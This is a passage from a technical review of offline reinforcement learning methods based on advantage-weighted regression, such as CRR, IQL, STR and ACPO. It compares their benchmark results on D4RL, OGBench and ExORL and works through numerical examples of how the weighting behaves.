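CRR was tested purely offline, with two different weights. It estimates the advantage A as Q(s,a) minus the average Q of a few actions sampled from the current policy. The exponential weight is exp(A/lambda), capped at 20. The binary weight is 1 if A is positive and 0 otherwise. For five of the sixteen control and locomotion tasks, the table compares CRR with D4PG, which has the same type of critic but trains its policy to maximise Q directly.

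| Task | Cloning | D4PG | CRR, exponential | CRR, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 386 | 855 | 664 | 860 |
| Walker walk | 417 | 939 | 901 | 936 |
| Humanoid run | 382 | 1 | 586 | 412 |
| Humanoid corridor | 220 | 4 | 918 | 484 |
| Rodent two-tap | 325 | 16 | 543 | 615 |

Exponential CRR beat behavior cloning on all sixteen tasks. D4PG did well on simple bodies but, unlike CRR, failed on the humanoid and the rodent, which have dozens of joints. Both methods use the same type of critic, which suggests that D4PG failed because it trains its policy to choose actions with high Q-values, while CRR trains its policy to copy recorded actions.

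The binary weight beat the exponential one on nine tasks and lost on seven. Wang, Novikov and colleagues suggest that a strict filter helps on simple tasks because a small set of good actions is enough to learn from, whereas with the exponential weight the policy still copies some poor actions. On humanoid run the binary filter kept only 10% to 12% of the data, which they think was too little. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the weights, because the critic evaluates the current policy and so changes along with them.

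When the finished CRR policy acts, it samples several actions and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q/lambda). Cloning has no critic and cannot do this. The published CRR scores all include this step, so part of CRR's margin over cloning may come from it instead of from the weighted training.

### One step of improvement

AWAC and CRR re-estimate Q as the policy changes, so they must evaluate a policy that did not produce the data. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) asked in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* whether this was worth the risk. Their one-step method learns the Q-function of the behaviour policy and improves the policy against it only once.

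The tests used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that became the field's standard benchmark. Its scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The locomotion tasks use three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from everything the agent did while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies.

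Over these nine datasets, cloning averaged 49 and one step with exponential weights averaged 73. Weighting helped most on the most varied data. On Hopper's medium-replay data the score rose from 21 to 94, while on HalfCheetah's medium data, which came from a single policy, it rose only from 42 to 49. Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose each method's constraint strength from six values by testing policies in the simulator. Cloning has no such setting, and a learner without access to its environment could not choose the value this way, so the margin somewhat overstates the benefit of weighting.

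To isolate the effect of the value estimate, one experiment used the same policy update throughout and varied how often the algorithm re-estimated Q. The update penalized KL(pi || mu) using a learned model of mu, so the result bears on AWR only indirectly. On Hopper's medium data, the one-step version scored 83 and the version that updated continually scored 54, but on HalfCheetah's random data the one-step version scored 7 and the other scored 16.

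They explain this by treating the critic's errors as hidden rewards. If each state-action pair has a fixed error, a policy's estimated Q is its true Q plus the discounted sum of the errors along its trajectories. Each round of improvement steers the policy towards pairs with positive errors, and the next critic has the same errors because it is trained on the same data. They illustrate this with a grid that has one good state worth 1 and many bad states whose noisy rewards average -0.5. With 100 recorded episodes, the policy was best after one step, because later rounds steered it towards bad states that had looked good by chance. On HalfCheetah, the critics used in training overestimated more and more, while critics trained afresh on independent data did not show the same bias.

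Repeated policy improvement works better than a single step on random data. Such data cover many actions, which keeps errors in the estimated Q-function small, and the behaviour policy is so poor that its Q-function is little help in finding good behaviour. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed medium-quality episodes into HalfCheetah's random data, a surprisingly small share was enough for the one-step method to overtake repeated improvement.

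### Expectile regression and IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), aims for several steps of improvement without ever evaluating an unrecorded action. It trains V(s) with an asymmetric squared loss. Writing u = Q(s,a) - V(s) for a recorded action, the loss is

L(u) = |tau - 1(u < 0)| × u^2

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. If V is too low for the action, u is positive and the squared error counts tau times. If V is too high, it counts 1 - tau times. At tau = 0.7, underestimates therefore cost 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, times as much as overestimates of the same size. The minimiser is called the tau-expectile of the action values, and it satisfies

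tau × average of max(Q - V, 0) = (1 - tau) × average of max(V - Q, 0)

At tau = 0.5 the loss is ordinary least squares and V is the average value of the recorded actions. In the three-action state, where the action values are 0, 1 and 2, this average is 0.60. The expectile is 0.84 at tau = 0.7, 1.22 at tau = 0.9 and 1.87 at tau = 0.99. As tau approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

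IQL then trains Q on the target r + gamma V(s'), which contains no next action, and extracts the policy with AWR, using A = Q(s,a) - V(s). Q averages over the possible next states, so the expectile favours good actions rather than lucky outcomes. The higher baseline lowers every weight in a state by the same factor. In the three-action state at lambda = 0.25, Z falls from 29 to 11, so states with a wide spread of values dominate training less.

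The benefit appears in tasks with several decisions, such as the earlier choice between Y, which gives a reward of 0.6, and X, which leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0. A sharp one-step policy picks Y because the value of X is only 0.5 under the behaviour policy. With tau = 0.7, the expectile estimate of the second state's value is 0.7, so IQL picks X and then takes the action with reward 1.

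On D4RL's locomotion data, IQL does only slightly better than one-step improvement with exponential weights, averaging 77 over the nine datasets against 73. Cloning averages 49, so the behaviour policy's own Q-function is enough to get most of the gain over cloning. The gap is much larger in D4RL's AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. IQL averages 57 over the four medium and large mazes, while the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues scores essentially zero.

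### Later re-tests

How much weight can a gap of 4 points bear? *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reran IQL with single details of the implementation altered. Five of the alterations each cut its total score by more than 100 points:

| Alteration to IQL | Fall in total score |
|---|---|
| Different learning rate for the policy | 14.4% |
| Policy whose spread is the same in every state | 14.6% |
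| Higher expectile | 16.2% |
| Policy and value networks not trained together | 16.3% |
| No rescaling of rewards | 17.2% |

IQL scores about 5% higher than one-step exponential weighting on locomotion. Any of these details changes the score by more than that, so the lead is weak evidence that the expectile critic helps. The drop in score from training the critic and policy separately is surprising, because IQL's critic never uses the policy. The drop at a higher expectile is easier to understand, because a V close to the maximum also follows the critic's largest overestimates.

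Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025), in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare IQL with newer algorithms and with a method of their own, BPR, that gets rid of the partition function Z(s). Taking logarithms of AWR's target policy and subtracting the result for one action from the result for another in the same state gives

ln pi*(a1|s) - ln pi*(a2|s) = ln mu(a1|s) - ln mu(a2|s) + [Q(s,a1) - Q(s,a2)]/lambda

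Z(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels. In the three-action state at lambda = 1, the log-probabilities of actions b and a differ by ln(0.4/0.5) + 1 = 0.78, which matches ln(0.467/0.215) for the target policy. BPR trains the network by least squares to reproduce such differences. This avoids both the estimate of Z(s) that hurt AWAC and the distortion from dropping Z(s). The approach comes from methods that fine-tune language models on pairs of ranked answers.

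Srinivasan and Knottenbelt exchange the roles of Q and mu in the problem and put their trade-off constant on ln mu. They set that constant to 1 on every task, which makes the solution exactly AWR's target policy at a temperature of 1. Unlike AWR, BPR needs a model of mu to train its policy, so it trains a network that gives each action an unnormalised score. It also draws both actions from the current policy, so it evaluates the critic on actions that may be missing from the data, which AWR avoids. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt acknowledge that such models of mu can be hard to train and can take a lot of computation.

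| Method | Locomotion, nine datasets | AntMaze, four medium and large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| IQL with AWR (2021) | 77 | 57 |
| TD3+BC (2021) | 75 | 3 |
| ReBRAC (2023) | 88 | 69 |
| BPR (2025) | 91 | 78 |

TD3+BC is Fujimoto and Gu's algorithm with the added cloning term, and ReBRAC is a reworked version of it with settings tuned for each dataset. The scores for the older methods come from their original papers, so some differences in tuning and implementation remain. Those differences are unlikely to explain the 21-point gap on the mazes. By 2025, IQL with AWR had become a baseline that researchers tried to improve on.

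The same paper explains why researchers came to call the locomotion tasks saturated. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, all ten methods score between 105 and 113, so the dataset no longer separates them. As stronger evidence, Srinivasan and Knottenbelt ran BPR with a critic that evaluates only the behaviour policy. It averaged 80 on the six datasets without expert data, against 83 for the full algorithm. They infer that the recorded behaviour was less poor than the field had assumed. If one step of policy improvement from the data reaches nearly the top score, a better critic has little room to raise it. The scores on saturated tasks are not all near 100, and most methods still get about 50 on HalfCheetah's medium data.

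On AntMaze's four larger mazes, BPR with a one-step critic averaged 29, while the earlier one-step method scored zero. An ensemble of four critics added at least 10 points on each maze. The policy extraction method and the number of critics therefore account for some of the gap that the expectile critic seemed to explain. The full BPR, whose critic follows the changing policy, still scored far higher, at 78.

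### Goal-reaching tasks on OGBench

OGBench is a newer suite with longer tasks. Its datasets have no rewards, and a single policy must reach any goal state given at test time. For training, the algorithms treat states reached later in a recording as the goals of the earlier actions. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, list success rates on sixteen tasks, averaged here by task type.

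| Method | How it works | Mazes, nine tasks | Object manipulation, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCBC | Cloning with a goal as extra input | 11% | 2% |
| GCIVL | Expectile V, policy by AWR | 25% | 22% |
| GCIQL | IQL's critic, with a separate Q | 25% | 40% |
| QRL | Value learned as a distance to the goal | 49% | 2% |
| HIQL | Expectile V, with subgoals | 65% | 16% |
| SAW | Expectile V and AWR, with a short-range teacher policy | 75% | 31% |
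| S²AW | SAW, with closer imitation of the teacher | 79% | 44% |

GCIVL is the simplest combination of IQL's value learning with AWR. It beat cloning on ten tasks, tied on four and lost on two, so the weights still improve on the behavior in the data. But it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of attempts overall, and in none in the largest mazes. GCIQL did better on manipulation, but this is not definite evidence about AWR. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes how IQL's critic can also train a policy that follows the gradient of Q, with a cloning term to keep it near the data.

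GCIVL learns only V, which saves a network, and estimates the advantage of a recorded action as V(s') - V(s), where s' is the state that followed. In a random environment, this estimate includes luck. If the risky lever led to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, and the safe lever to a state worth 0.9, the weights would be the same as those from single returns, and the policy would prefer the risky lever at every temperature. The expectile adds a second bias. It favours lucky transitions as well as good actions, because there is no Q-function to average over outcomes. At tau = 0.7, the expectile of the risky lever's outcomes is 0.7, although the lever is worth 0.5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge both biases but note that the estimator performs well in practice.

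Long distances to the goal cause a more general problem. Suppose the reward is -1 per step until the goal, gamma is 0.99, and lambda is 1/3, the value Zhou and colleagues use on their tasks. With exact values, when the goal is 10 steps away, an action that moves one step closer gets about 230 times the weight of one that moves one step further away. At 100 steps the ratio is 9, and at 500 steps it is 1.04, so the method is almost plain cloning. Small errors in V can then outweigh the real difference between the actions.

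The leading methods in the table keep the exponential weights and add nearby subgoals. HIQL, from 2023, chooses a subgoal a few steps ahead, then an action that leads there. SAW uses AWR to train a teacher policy on nearby goals, then trains the main policy to agree with the teacher, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the goal closer. In the ant mazes, GCIVL's success rate falls from 72% in the medium maze to 16% in the large one and 0% in the giant one, while HIQL's falls from 96% to 91% and 65%.

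## Datasets in which good actions are rare

Many of the benchmark datasets contain plenty of good behaviour. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists scores for a policy that clones only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. On D4RL's six medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, this policy averages 82, compared with 49 for cloning every episode and 83 for IQL. Records from real operators may contain much less good behaviour. AWR's target policy multiplies mu(a|s) by a weight, so a good action that the operators seldom took starts with a low probability.

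### One action in a hundred

Singh and colleagues give the example of driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but when drivers merge onto a highway, many hesitate and few do it well. Suppose each situation has one good action, which the data contain with probability p, and all other actions are worse by the same gap in value. The odds of the good action under the target policy are then

pi*/(1 - pi*) = p/(1 - p) × exp(gap/lambda)

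If only 1% of the recorded drivers merge well, the odds of a good merge in the data are 1 to 99. For the policy to merge well half the time, the exponential must reach 99, so the advantage gap must be ln 99 ≈ 4.6 times lambda. That policy has a KL divergence from mu of 1.6 nats, and a policy that always merges well has a divergence of 4.6 nats. At the red light, where 90% of drivers stop, a policy that always stops has a divergence of only 0.1 nats. A limit of 0.11 nats in every state would let the policy always stop at the light, but would raise the share of good merges only from 1% to about 8.5%.

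AWR limits the average divergence from the behavior policy, so its policy can diverge more at the merge than at the light. But it penalizes each nat of divergence by the same lambda in both states. The table gives the probability of the good action when the gap is 1 in both states. In the last column, the critic wrongly rates running the light 0.5 above stopping.

| Temperature | Good merge (1% in data) | Stop at red light (90% in data) | Stop at red light, wrong critic |
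|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 96% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 99% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 99.9% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 89% | 99.99% | 24% |

A low temperature would work in both states if the critic were exact. When the critic makes mistakes, the policy needs a low temperature at the merge and a high one at the light, where the drivers' agreement is better evidence than the critic's estimate.

The usual cap on the weights makes the rare action even harder to learn. At lambda = 0.15 the good merge has a weight of about 735, and a cap of 20 cuts its probability from 89% to 18%.

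### A maze with corridors and rooms

Singh and colleagues built a maze in which this conflict determines whether the agent reaches the goal. In the narrow corridors, the recorded agent always moved towards the goal. In the wide rooms, it stepped away from the exit 80% of the time and took the other actions the remaining 20%. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. AWR failed at every temperature they tried. At 0.1 it quickly reached the third part of the maze and then got stuck in a corridor, and at 1.0 it reached that corridor less often. Their own method succeeded in 80% of attempts.

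Sparse rewards make the rooms harder than you would expect from the 80%. Suppose the discount is 0.99, the goal is 20 steps away and the critic has learned optimal values. Stepping closer is then worth only 0.016 more than stepping away. If steps closer make up 5% of the data, lambda has to be below 0.006 for the policy to step closer as often as it steps away.

Singh and colleagues call such datasets heteroskedastic, meaning that behaviour varies much more in some states than in others. They measure this for a policy pi by

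C_diff = average over pairs of visited states of [sqrt(D(s1)/d(s1)) - sqrt(D(s2)/d(s2))]^2

where D(s) is the divergence of pi from mu in state s, and d(s) is the state's share of the data. The measure is zero if the policy departs equally far from mu in equally common states, however far that is. If the merge and the light each make up half the data, a policy that always acts well has a C_diff of about 3.3. They prove that a large C_diff forces a trade-off on any learner with one constraint strength. A strong constraint limits how much the policy can improve, and a weak one loses the guarantee that it does not get worse.

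In practice they used a simpler measure, the standard deviation of D(s) across states. It was 2 on D4RL's AntMaze datasets, but 18 and 9 on two new kinds of dataset they collected in the same mazes. On the four new datasets, IQL, which extracts its policy with AWR, had an average score of 43. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions, averaged 55. Their method, ReDS, averaged 61.

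ReDS trains a second policy by weighted regression with the sign of the advantage reversed. The weights, exp(-A/lambda), pick out poor actions that are common in the data, and ReDS then lowers the Q-values of those actions in CQL. The learned policy can therefore move away from common bad actions with little penalty.

The policies that collected D4RL's data were about equally varied in every state, which may explain why density constraints do well on it. ReDS scored about the same as existing methods on D4RL.

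### Supported Trust Region optimisation

A support constraint only requires that pi(a|s) = 0 wherever mu(a|s) = 0. It allows a policy that always merges well, without penalty, whether 90% or 1% of drivers did so. The best policy under this constraint takes the most valuable recorded action in every state.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach that policy by repeating AWR's update. Their algorithm, STR, starts from pi_1 = mu and computes

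pi_{i+1}(a|s) = pi_i(a|s) exp(A_i(s,a)/lambda) / Z_i(s)

where A_i is the advantage under the current policy pi_i. The exponential is never zero, so no update adds an action that mu never takes. Each policy stays close to the one before it, but the sequence can move far from mu.

Suppose the gap equals lambda at the merge. AWAC also re-estimates the advantages, but it multiplies mu by the weights at every update, so its policy merges well 2.7% of the time however long it trains. STR multiplies its previous policy by the weights, so it merges well 60% of the time after five updates and 99.6% after ten. No single update moves the policy by more than 0.13 nats.

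With a fixed critic and a single decision, ten such updates give exactly the policy that AWR would reach in one step at a tenth of the temperature. STR differs because it evaluates each new policy before the next update. In the earlier choice between Y and X, a sharp one-step policy picks Y. At lambda = 0.1, STR's first update learns the right action to take after X. The critic then values X at 1 and Y at 0.6, and after the second update the policy takes X 95% of the time.

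A trained network can drift outside the data, and repeated updates would compound the drift. STR therefore imitates recorded actions only, with the weight

[pi_i(a|s)/mu(a|s)] × exp(A_i(s,a)/lambda)

The ratio lets STR use the dataset in place of samples from pi_i, and actions missing from the data get no weight. Unlike AWR, STR needs a model of mu. Mao and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the recorded actions and rescale the ratios within each batch to reduce their variance. There is evidence that using recorded actions matters. ABM, an earlier method that loosens the constraint by imitating actions sampled from a learned policy, averaged 33 on fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets, below cloning's 52.

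With exact action values, Mao and colleagues prove that every update improves the policy until it is the best one the support allows. With a learned critic, they prove a weaker result. Leaving out a term that vanishes with enough critic training, it is

J(pi_{i+1}) - J(pi_i) ≥ lambda/(1 - gamma) × KL(pi_{i+1} || pi_i) - 2 alpha/(1 - gamma)^2 × [gamma E + sqrt(C × err)]

Here alpha is the largest possible return divided by lambda, the KL is an average over the states that pi_i visits, E is the largest expected advantage in any state, C is the concentrability coefficient, and err bounds the critic's squared error.

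Mao and colleagues call this safe improvement, but the right-hand side can be negative, so the bound only limits how much worse one update can make the policy. Raising lambda shrinks this possible loss, but it shrinks the gain in the same proportion as the critic's term, so a small step does not make up for a poor critic. For a policy that always takes an action recorded 1% of the time, C is at least 100, which multiplies the critic's root error by at least ten.

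Mao and colleagues compared STR with other methods on D4RL. The table shows averages over the three robots for each type of locomotion data, and over the four larger AntMaze tasks.

| Data | Cloning | AWAC | IQL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Medium | 56 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Medium-replay | 28 | 64 | 71 | 78 |
| Medium-expert | 71 | 92 | 96 | 106 |
| Expert | 104 | 100 | 105 | 106 |
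| Medium and large AntMaze | 0 | 0 | 59 | 65 |

STR's lead over AWAC is largest on AntMaze, where they score 65 and 0. On the locomotion data, the lead is largest for medium data, at 16 points. STR has almost no lead over IQL on expert data, where the behaviour policy is already good. AWAC and STR both bootstrap from the current policy's actions, so comparing them is a closer test of the constraint than comparing STR with IQL. In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the critic and the policy to convergence at every update, with the same strong constraint for all methods. On HalfCheetah's random data, AWR and AWAC barely improved on the behaviour policy, while STR kept improving. AWAC also lost much of its performance at some updates on two other datasets.

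They then varied the temperature. STR beat AWAC at every setting on three datasets, but on Hopper's medium data both overestimated values and became unstable once the constraint was loose enough.

### Reweighting whole episodes

Another approach changes the dataset and leaves AWR as it is. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, sample every step of an episode with probability proportional to exp(G/c), where G is the episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c is a temperature for episodes. This is equivalent to having data from a better behaviour policy, which any offline algorithm can then stay close to.

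If 1% of episodes have a return of 1 and the rest have a return of 0, weighting each episode by exp(return/c) with c = 0.2 raises the good episodes' share of the total training weight from 1% to 60%. An episode's return adds up many small advantages, so these weights can separate good driving from bad even when no single action stands out.

Hong and colleagues mixed random data with expert or medium data in four simulated locomotion tasks, with the expert or medium data making up 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the mixture. They tested IQL, CQL, TD3+BC and behavior cloning with several sampling methods. Weighting by return beat uniform sampling at every ratio for all four algorithms. With 5% to 10% good data, the algorithms scored about as well as they do with uniform sampling on a full expert dataset.

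They also tried keeping only the best 10% of episodes. This helped a little at higher ratios but not at 1%, where nine in ten of the kept episodes are still random.

On 30 ordinary D4RL datasets, weighting made little difference to the three offline algorithms. Hong and colleagues explain why weighting helps more on some datasets by how far the best returns lie above the average. They measure this as the mean of (G - average G)^2 over all episodes, counting episodes below the average as zero. If a share p of episodes returns 1 and the rest return 0, the measure equals p(1 - p)^2, which is largest when a third of the episodes return 1. Among datasets with similar average returns, those that scored higher on this measure gained more from weighting.

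The theory assumes a deterministic environment. If outcomes are random, the weights favour lucky episodes, just as AWR's weights do when computed from single returns. A variant subtracts the return expected from the episode's starting state, which corrects for easy starts but not for later luck. Weighting still beat uniform sampling in simple control tasks with random dynamics, though Hong and colleagues tested only CQL there. The method also needs complete episodes, and it gives a good stretch inside a bad episode the same low weight as the rest.

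### Changing the loss and the sampling

Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, keeps the weights on individual actions but looks at what the bad ones do to the fit. Suppose the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, so the training loss is weighted squared error. If the data contain a share e of bad actions, the fitted centre m differs from the centre m_good that the good actions alone would give by at most

e × average over bad actions of [w × |a - m_good|] / average of w over all actions

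Suppose the good steering angle is 1 and makes up 1% of the data, and the bad angle is 0 and makes up the rest. With a weight of 20 on the good action and 1 on the bad, the bound is 0.83, and the policy steers at 0.17, an angle no driver chose.

The far-off actions strongly affect the policy because the gradient of squared error grows with distance. Corruption-averse AWR (CAWR) therefore replaces squared error with losses whose gradients grow more slowly or shrink with distance. But reducing the effect of outliers helps only if the good actions are not the outliers. Absolute error, for example, moves the policy to the weighted median. In the steering example, the median is the bad angle, 0, because the bad actions still have 83% of the weight.

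CAWR also samples examples in proportion to a function of their advantage. The loss then applies the weights again, which is like halving the temperature if the function is exponential. In the steering example, sampling in proportion to the weights and then weighting the good action by 20 gives it 80% of the total weight, so the median jumps to 1.

Hu tested the changes on the Hopper medium dataset with a pretrained critic. Each score is the highest the policy reached at any point in training, which inflates all the scores.

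| Loss | Uniform sampling | Advantage sampling, rescaled | Advantage sampling, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 59 | 84 | 77 |
| Absolute error | 61 | 87 | 81 |
| Flat (gradient fades to zero) | 76 | 47 | 96 |

"Rescaled" means the method first subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. With uniform sampling, absolute error gains only 2 points over squared error. Sampling by advantage adds 18 to 26 points to both losses. The flat loss had the best single score but also the least predictable results, falling as low as 30 under other sampling rules.

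In the full algorithm, which trains the critic alongside the policy, absolute error and rescaled sampling raised the score on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset to 93, from 63 in Hu's rerun of IQL. But half of that dataset comes from an expert, and Hu did not test mixtures in which good actions are as rare as 1%.

### Constraints that adapt

*Adaptive Advantage-Guided Policy Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces A2PR, which pulls the policy only towards actions that look good. It trains a generative model on recorded actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold. In each state, it compares the recorded action with one from the model and keeps the better one. If that action's advantage exceeds the threshold, the loss trains the policy both to stay close to it and to increase Q. Otherwise, the loss trains the policy only to increase Q. A2PR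 therefore replaces exponential weights with a yes-or-no test, and the policy depends most on the critic in states where no good action is known.

A2PR averaged 75 on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, against 60 for IQL, and 80 against 65 on the six AntMaze tasks. Liu and colleagues built a small maze with three destinations, worth 4, 2 and 1. Only 5% of the recorded trajectories went to the best destination, while 45% went to the next and 50% to the worst. A2PR learned to reach the best destination, but TD3+BC did not. They did not run AWR on this maze. If the destination were a single choice, AWR's target policy would pick the best one 37% of the time at lambda = 1 and 84% at lambda = 0.5, so the maze is a weak test of exponential weights. On a harder mixture of 99% random and 1% expert data, A2PR did far better than both TD3+BC and IQL.

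Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put cloning, AWR and the support constraint on one scale. They maximise expected value plus a bonus for randomness, while keeping the average of ln mu(a|s) over the policy's actions above a limit. In this report's notation the solution is

pi*(a|s) proportional to mu(a|s)^kappa × exp(A(s,a)/lambda)

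Setting kappa to 1 gives AWR. At 0 the policy depends on mu only through its support, and at large values it copies the most common actions. The corresponding regression weight is exp(A/lambda) times mu(a|s)^(kappa - 1), so the method needs a model of mu unless kappa is 1. The table shows the effect of kappa in the driving example when the gap equals lambda.

| kappa | Good merge (1% in data) | Stop at red light (90% in data) |
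|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 89% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 99.5% |

With kappa at 0, the policy stops at the red light less often than the drivers did, even though the critic is exactly right. The bonus for randomness spreads probability over the other actions, and the drivers' preference no longer offsets it. The proofs that any increasing weight improves on mu do not apply to these weights, which also depend on mu.

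Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts kappa during training. It raises kappa when the policy's actions become too unlikely under the model of mu and lowers it otherwise. It still uses one kappa for all states, so no setting in the table suits both the merge and the light. Han and colleagues compared ACPO with fixed settings that imitate cloning, AWAC and the pure support constraint, training the critic the same way in each case. ACPO did best on all six datasets. It averaged 89 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 77 for IQL, and 72 on six AntMaze tasks, compared with 64 for IQL.

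### When a tight constraint helps

Kappa usually rose early in ACPO's training and fell later. Han and colleagues attribute this to the critic's early estimates, which are so poor that the policy does better by staying with common actions.

A critic can also remain poor. Han and colleagues tested several methods on NeoRL2, a set of simulated tasks from industry, nuclear fusion and medicine with little data and delayed effects. On its blood-glucose task, cloning scored 75, CQL 11 and ACPO 95. On a running task with safety limits, cloning scored 70 and ACPO 67, and no method matched the data's own score of 74.

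Staying close to the behaviour policy also helps on narrow expert data. In Hu's tests on HalfCheetah's expert data, cloning scored 94 and the full CAWR scored 91. Mao and colleagues found that STR severely overestimated values on Hopper's expert data when its policy was initialised randomly instead of as a clone of the behaviour policy.

The critic also has little data on rare actions, and no constraint on the policy changes that. Suppose each of twenty rare actions appears ten times in the data and succeeds half the time. The luckiest will have succeeded about eight times in ten, so it will look better than a common action that succeeds 60% of the time over hundreds of examples. A support constraint lets the policy move entirely to the lucky action, whereas AWR at a moderate temperature mostly keeps to the common one.

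## Controlled comparisons of ways to extract a policy

To separate the quality of the extraction step from that of the value estimates, researchers train one value function, freeze it, and extract policies from it with different methods. This works only with critics whose training doesn't depend on the policy, such as IQL's.

### Two rivals to weighted regression

DDPG+BC trains the policy to climb the critic. The name joins behaviour cloning to deep deterministic policy gradient, an online algorithm that follows the slope of Q. For each recorded pair (s,a) it maximises

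Q(s, m(s)) + b × ln pi(a|s)

where m(s) is the policy's mean action and b sets the strength of the cloning penalty. AWR uses the critic only to score recorded actions. DDPG+BC differentiates Q with respect to the action, so the critic also tells the network in which direction to change it.

Suppose the data for a state contain three throttle settings, -0.4, 0 and 0.4, equally often, and the critic's value rises by 1 for each unit of throttle. With a Gaussian policy whose standard deviation is 1, the mean action under DDPG+BC is the average recorded action plus the critic's slope divided by b. With b = 2, that is 0.5, which is higher than any recorded setting. The mean action under AWR is the weighted average of the three settings, which is 0.39 at lambda = 0.1 and stays below 0.4 at every temperature. The 0.5 setting is better only if the value really keeps rising beyond 0.4, which can't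 be checked with these data because they contain no higher settings.

The objective comes from Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC, which did badly on the larger AntMaze tasks. Unlike a frozen critic, however, TD3+BC's critic bootstraps from the policy's actions.

The other alternative to AWR is best-of-N sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking. It clones the behaviour policy, draws N actions from the clone in each state, and takes the one with the highest Q. After cloning, it needs no gradient and no further policy training. The probability that an action appears among N draws is at most N times its probability in one draw, so the resulting policy's KL divergence from the clone is at most ln N. *Value Flows* (2025) describes this as an implicit KL constraint. In the three-action state, the behaviour policy takes the best action 10% of the time, and best-of-16 takes it 81% of the time.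 Best-of-16 has an expected Q of 1.81, against 1.93 for AWR's target policy at lambda = 0.25.

### 15,488 runs

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which framed the debate, compared AWR, DDPG+BC and best-of-N sampling in eight environments, with two critics in each. One critic was always IQL's. The other was SARSA, a one-step critic that learns the behaviour policy's Q-function, except in the two goal-reaching environments, where it was a contrastive critic. That critic learns to tell apart states that followed an action in the same recording and random states, and its score estimates how likely the behaviour policy is to reach a given goal.

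They also separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy. For every combination, they trained with eight random seeds and kept the best constraint strength, for a total of 15,488 runs. The table shows scores averaged over all the data sizes, so they are lower than scores on a full dataset.

| Environment | AWR, IQL critic | DDPG+BC, IQL critic | Best-of-N, IQL critic | AWR, other critic | DDPG+BC, other critic | Best-of-N, other critic |
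|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker | 99 | 191 | 140 | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| ExORL cheetah | 71 | 101 | 77 | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Ant maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 | 56 | 61 | 50 |
| Walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Robot arm from images | 23 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 15 |

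If scores within 5% of the best count as ties, DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. The exception was the robot arm with IQL's critic, where AWR scored 23 and DDPG+BC scored 20.

DDPG+BC's lead over AWR varies widely. On the two ExORL robots, it scored 1.4 to 2.1 times as high. Over the other twelve settings it averaged 51 against AWR's 46, and on Hopper with IQL's critic the two were nearly equal. The ExORL data come from agents that explored without any task, so they contain a wide variety of actions, most of them bad for running. Such data favour a method that follows the critic's slope, because they constrain the critic over many actions but contain few good ones to copy.

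Park and colleagues conclude that the choice of extraction method often matters more than the choice of critic. On the ExORL walker, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC adds 92 points with IQL's critic, while switching critics changes either method's score by at most 5. The exception is the single-goal ant maze, where the reward is sparse and the route is long, and no extraction method scored above zero with the SARSA critic.

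Varying the amount of data showed what limits each method. In the any-goal ant maze, AWR's score rose with the amount of policy data at every temperature and gained little from more value data. DDPG+BC behaved the same way when b was large, but with a small b it improved with more value data. At b = 1 it did well across the whole grid, even with only 100,000 steps of data. A team that collects more data to improve its critic may therefore lose much of the benefit by using AWR. On the ExORL walker, AWR remained weak even at lambda = 0.01, so sharper weighting did not close the gap.

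### Why AWR fell behind

Park and colleagues offer three reasons. One is that AWR's actions stay inside the convex hull of the recorded actions, which is the set of their weighted averages. DDPG+BC can choose actions outside it, as in the throttle example. On the ExORL walker, AWR's actions clustered around zero, while DDPG+BC's spread over a much wider range.

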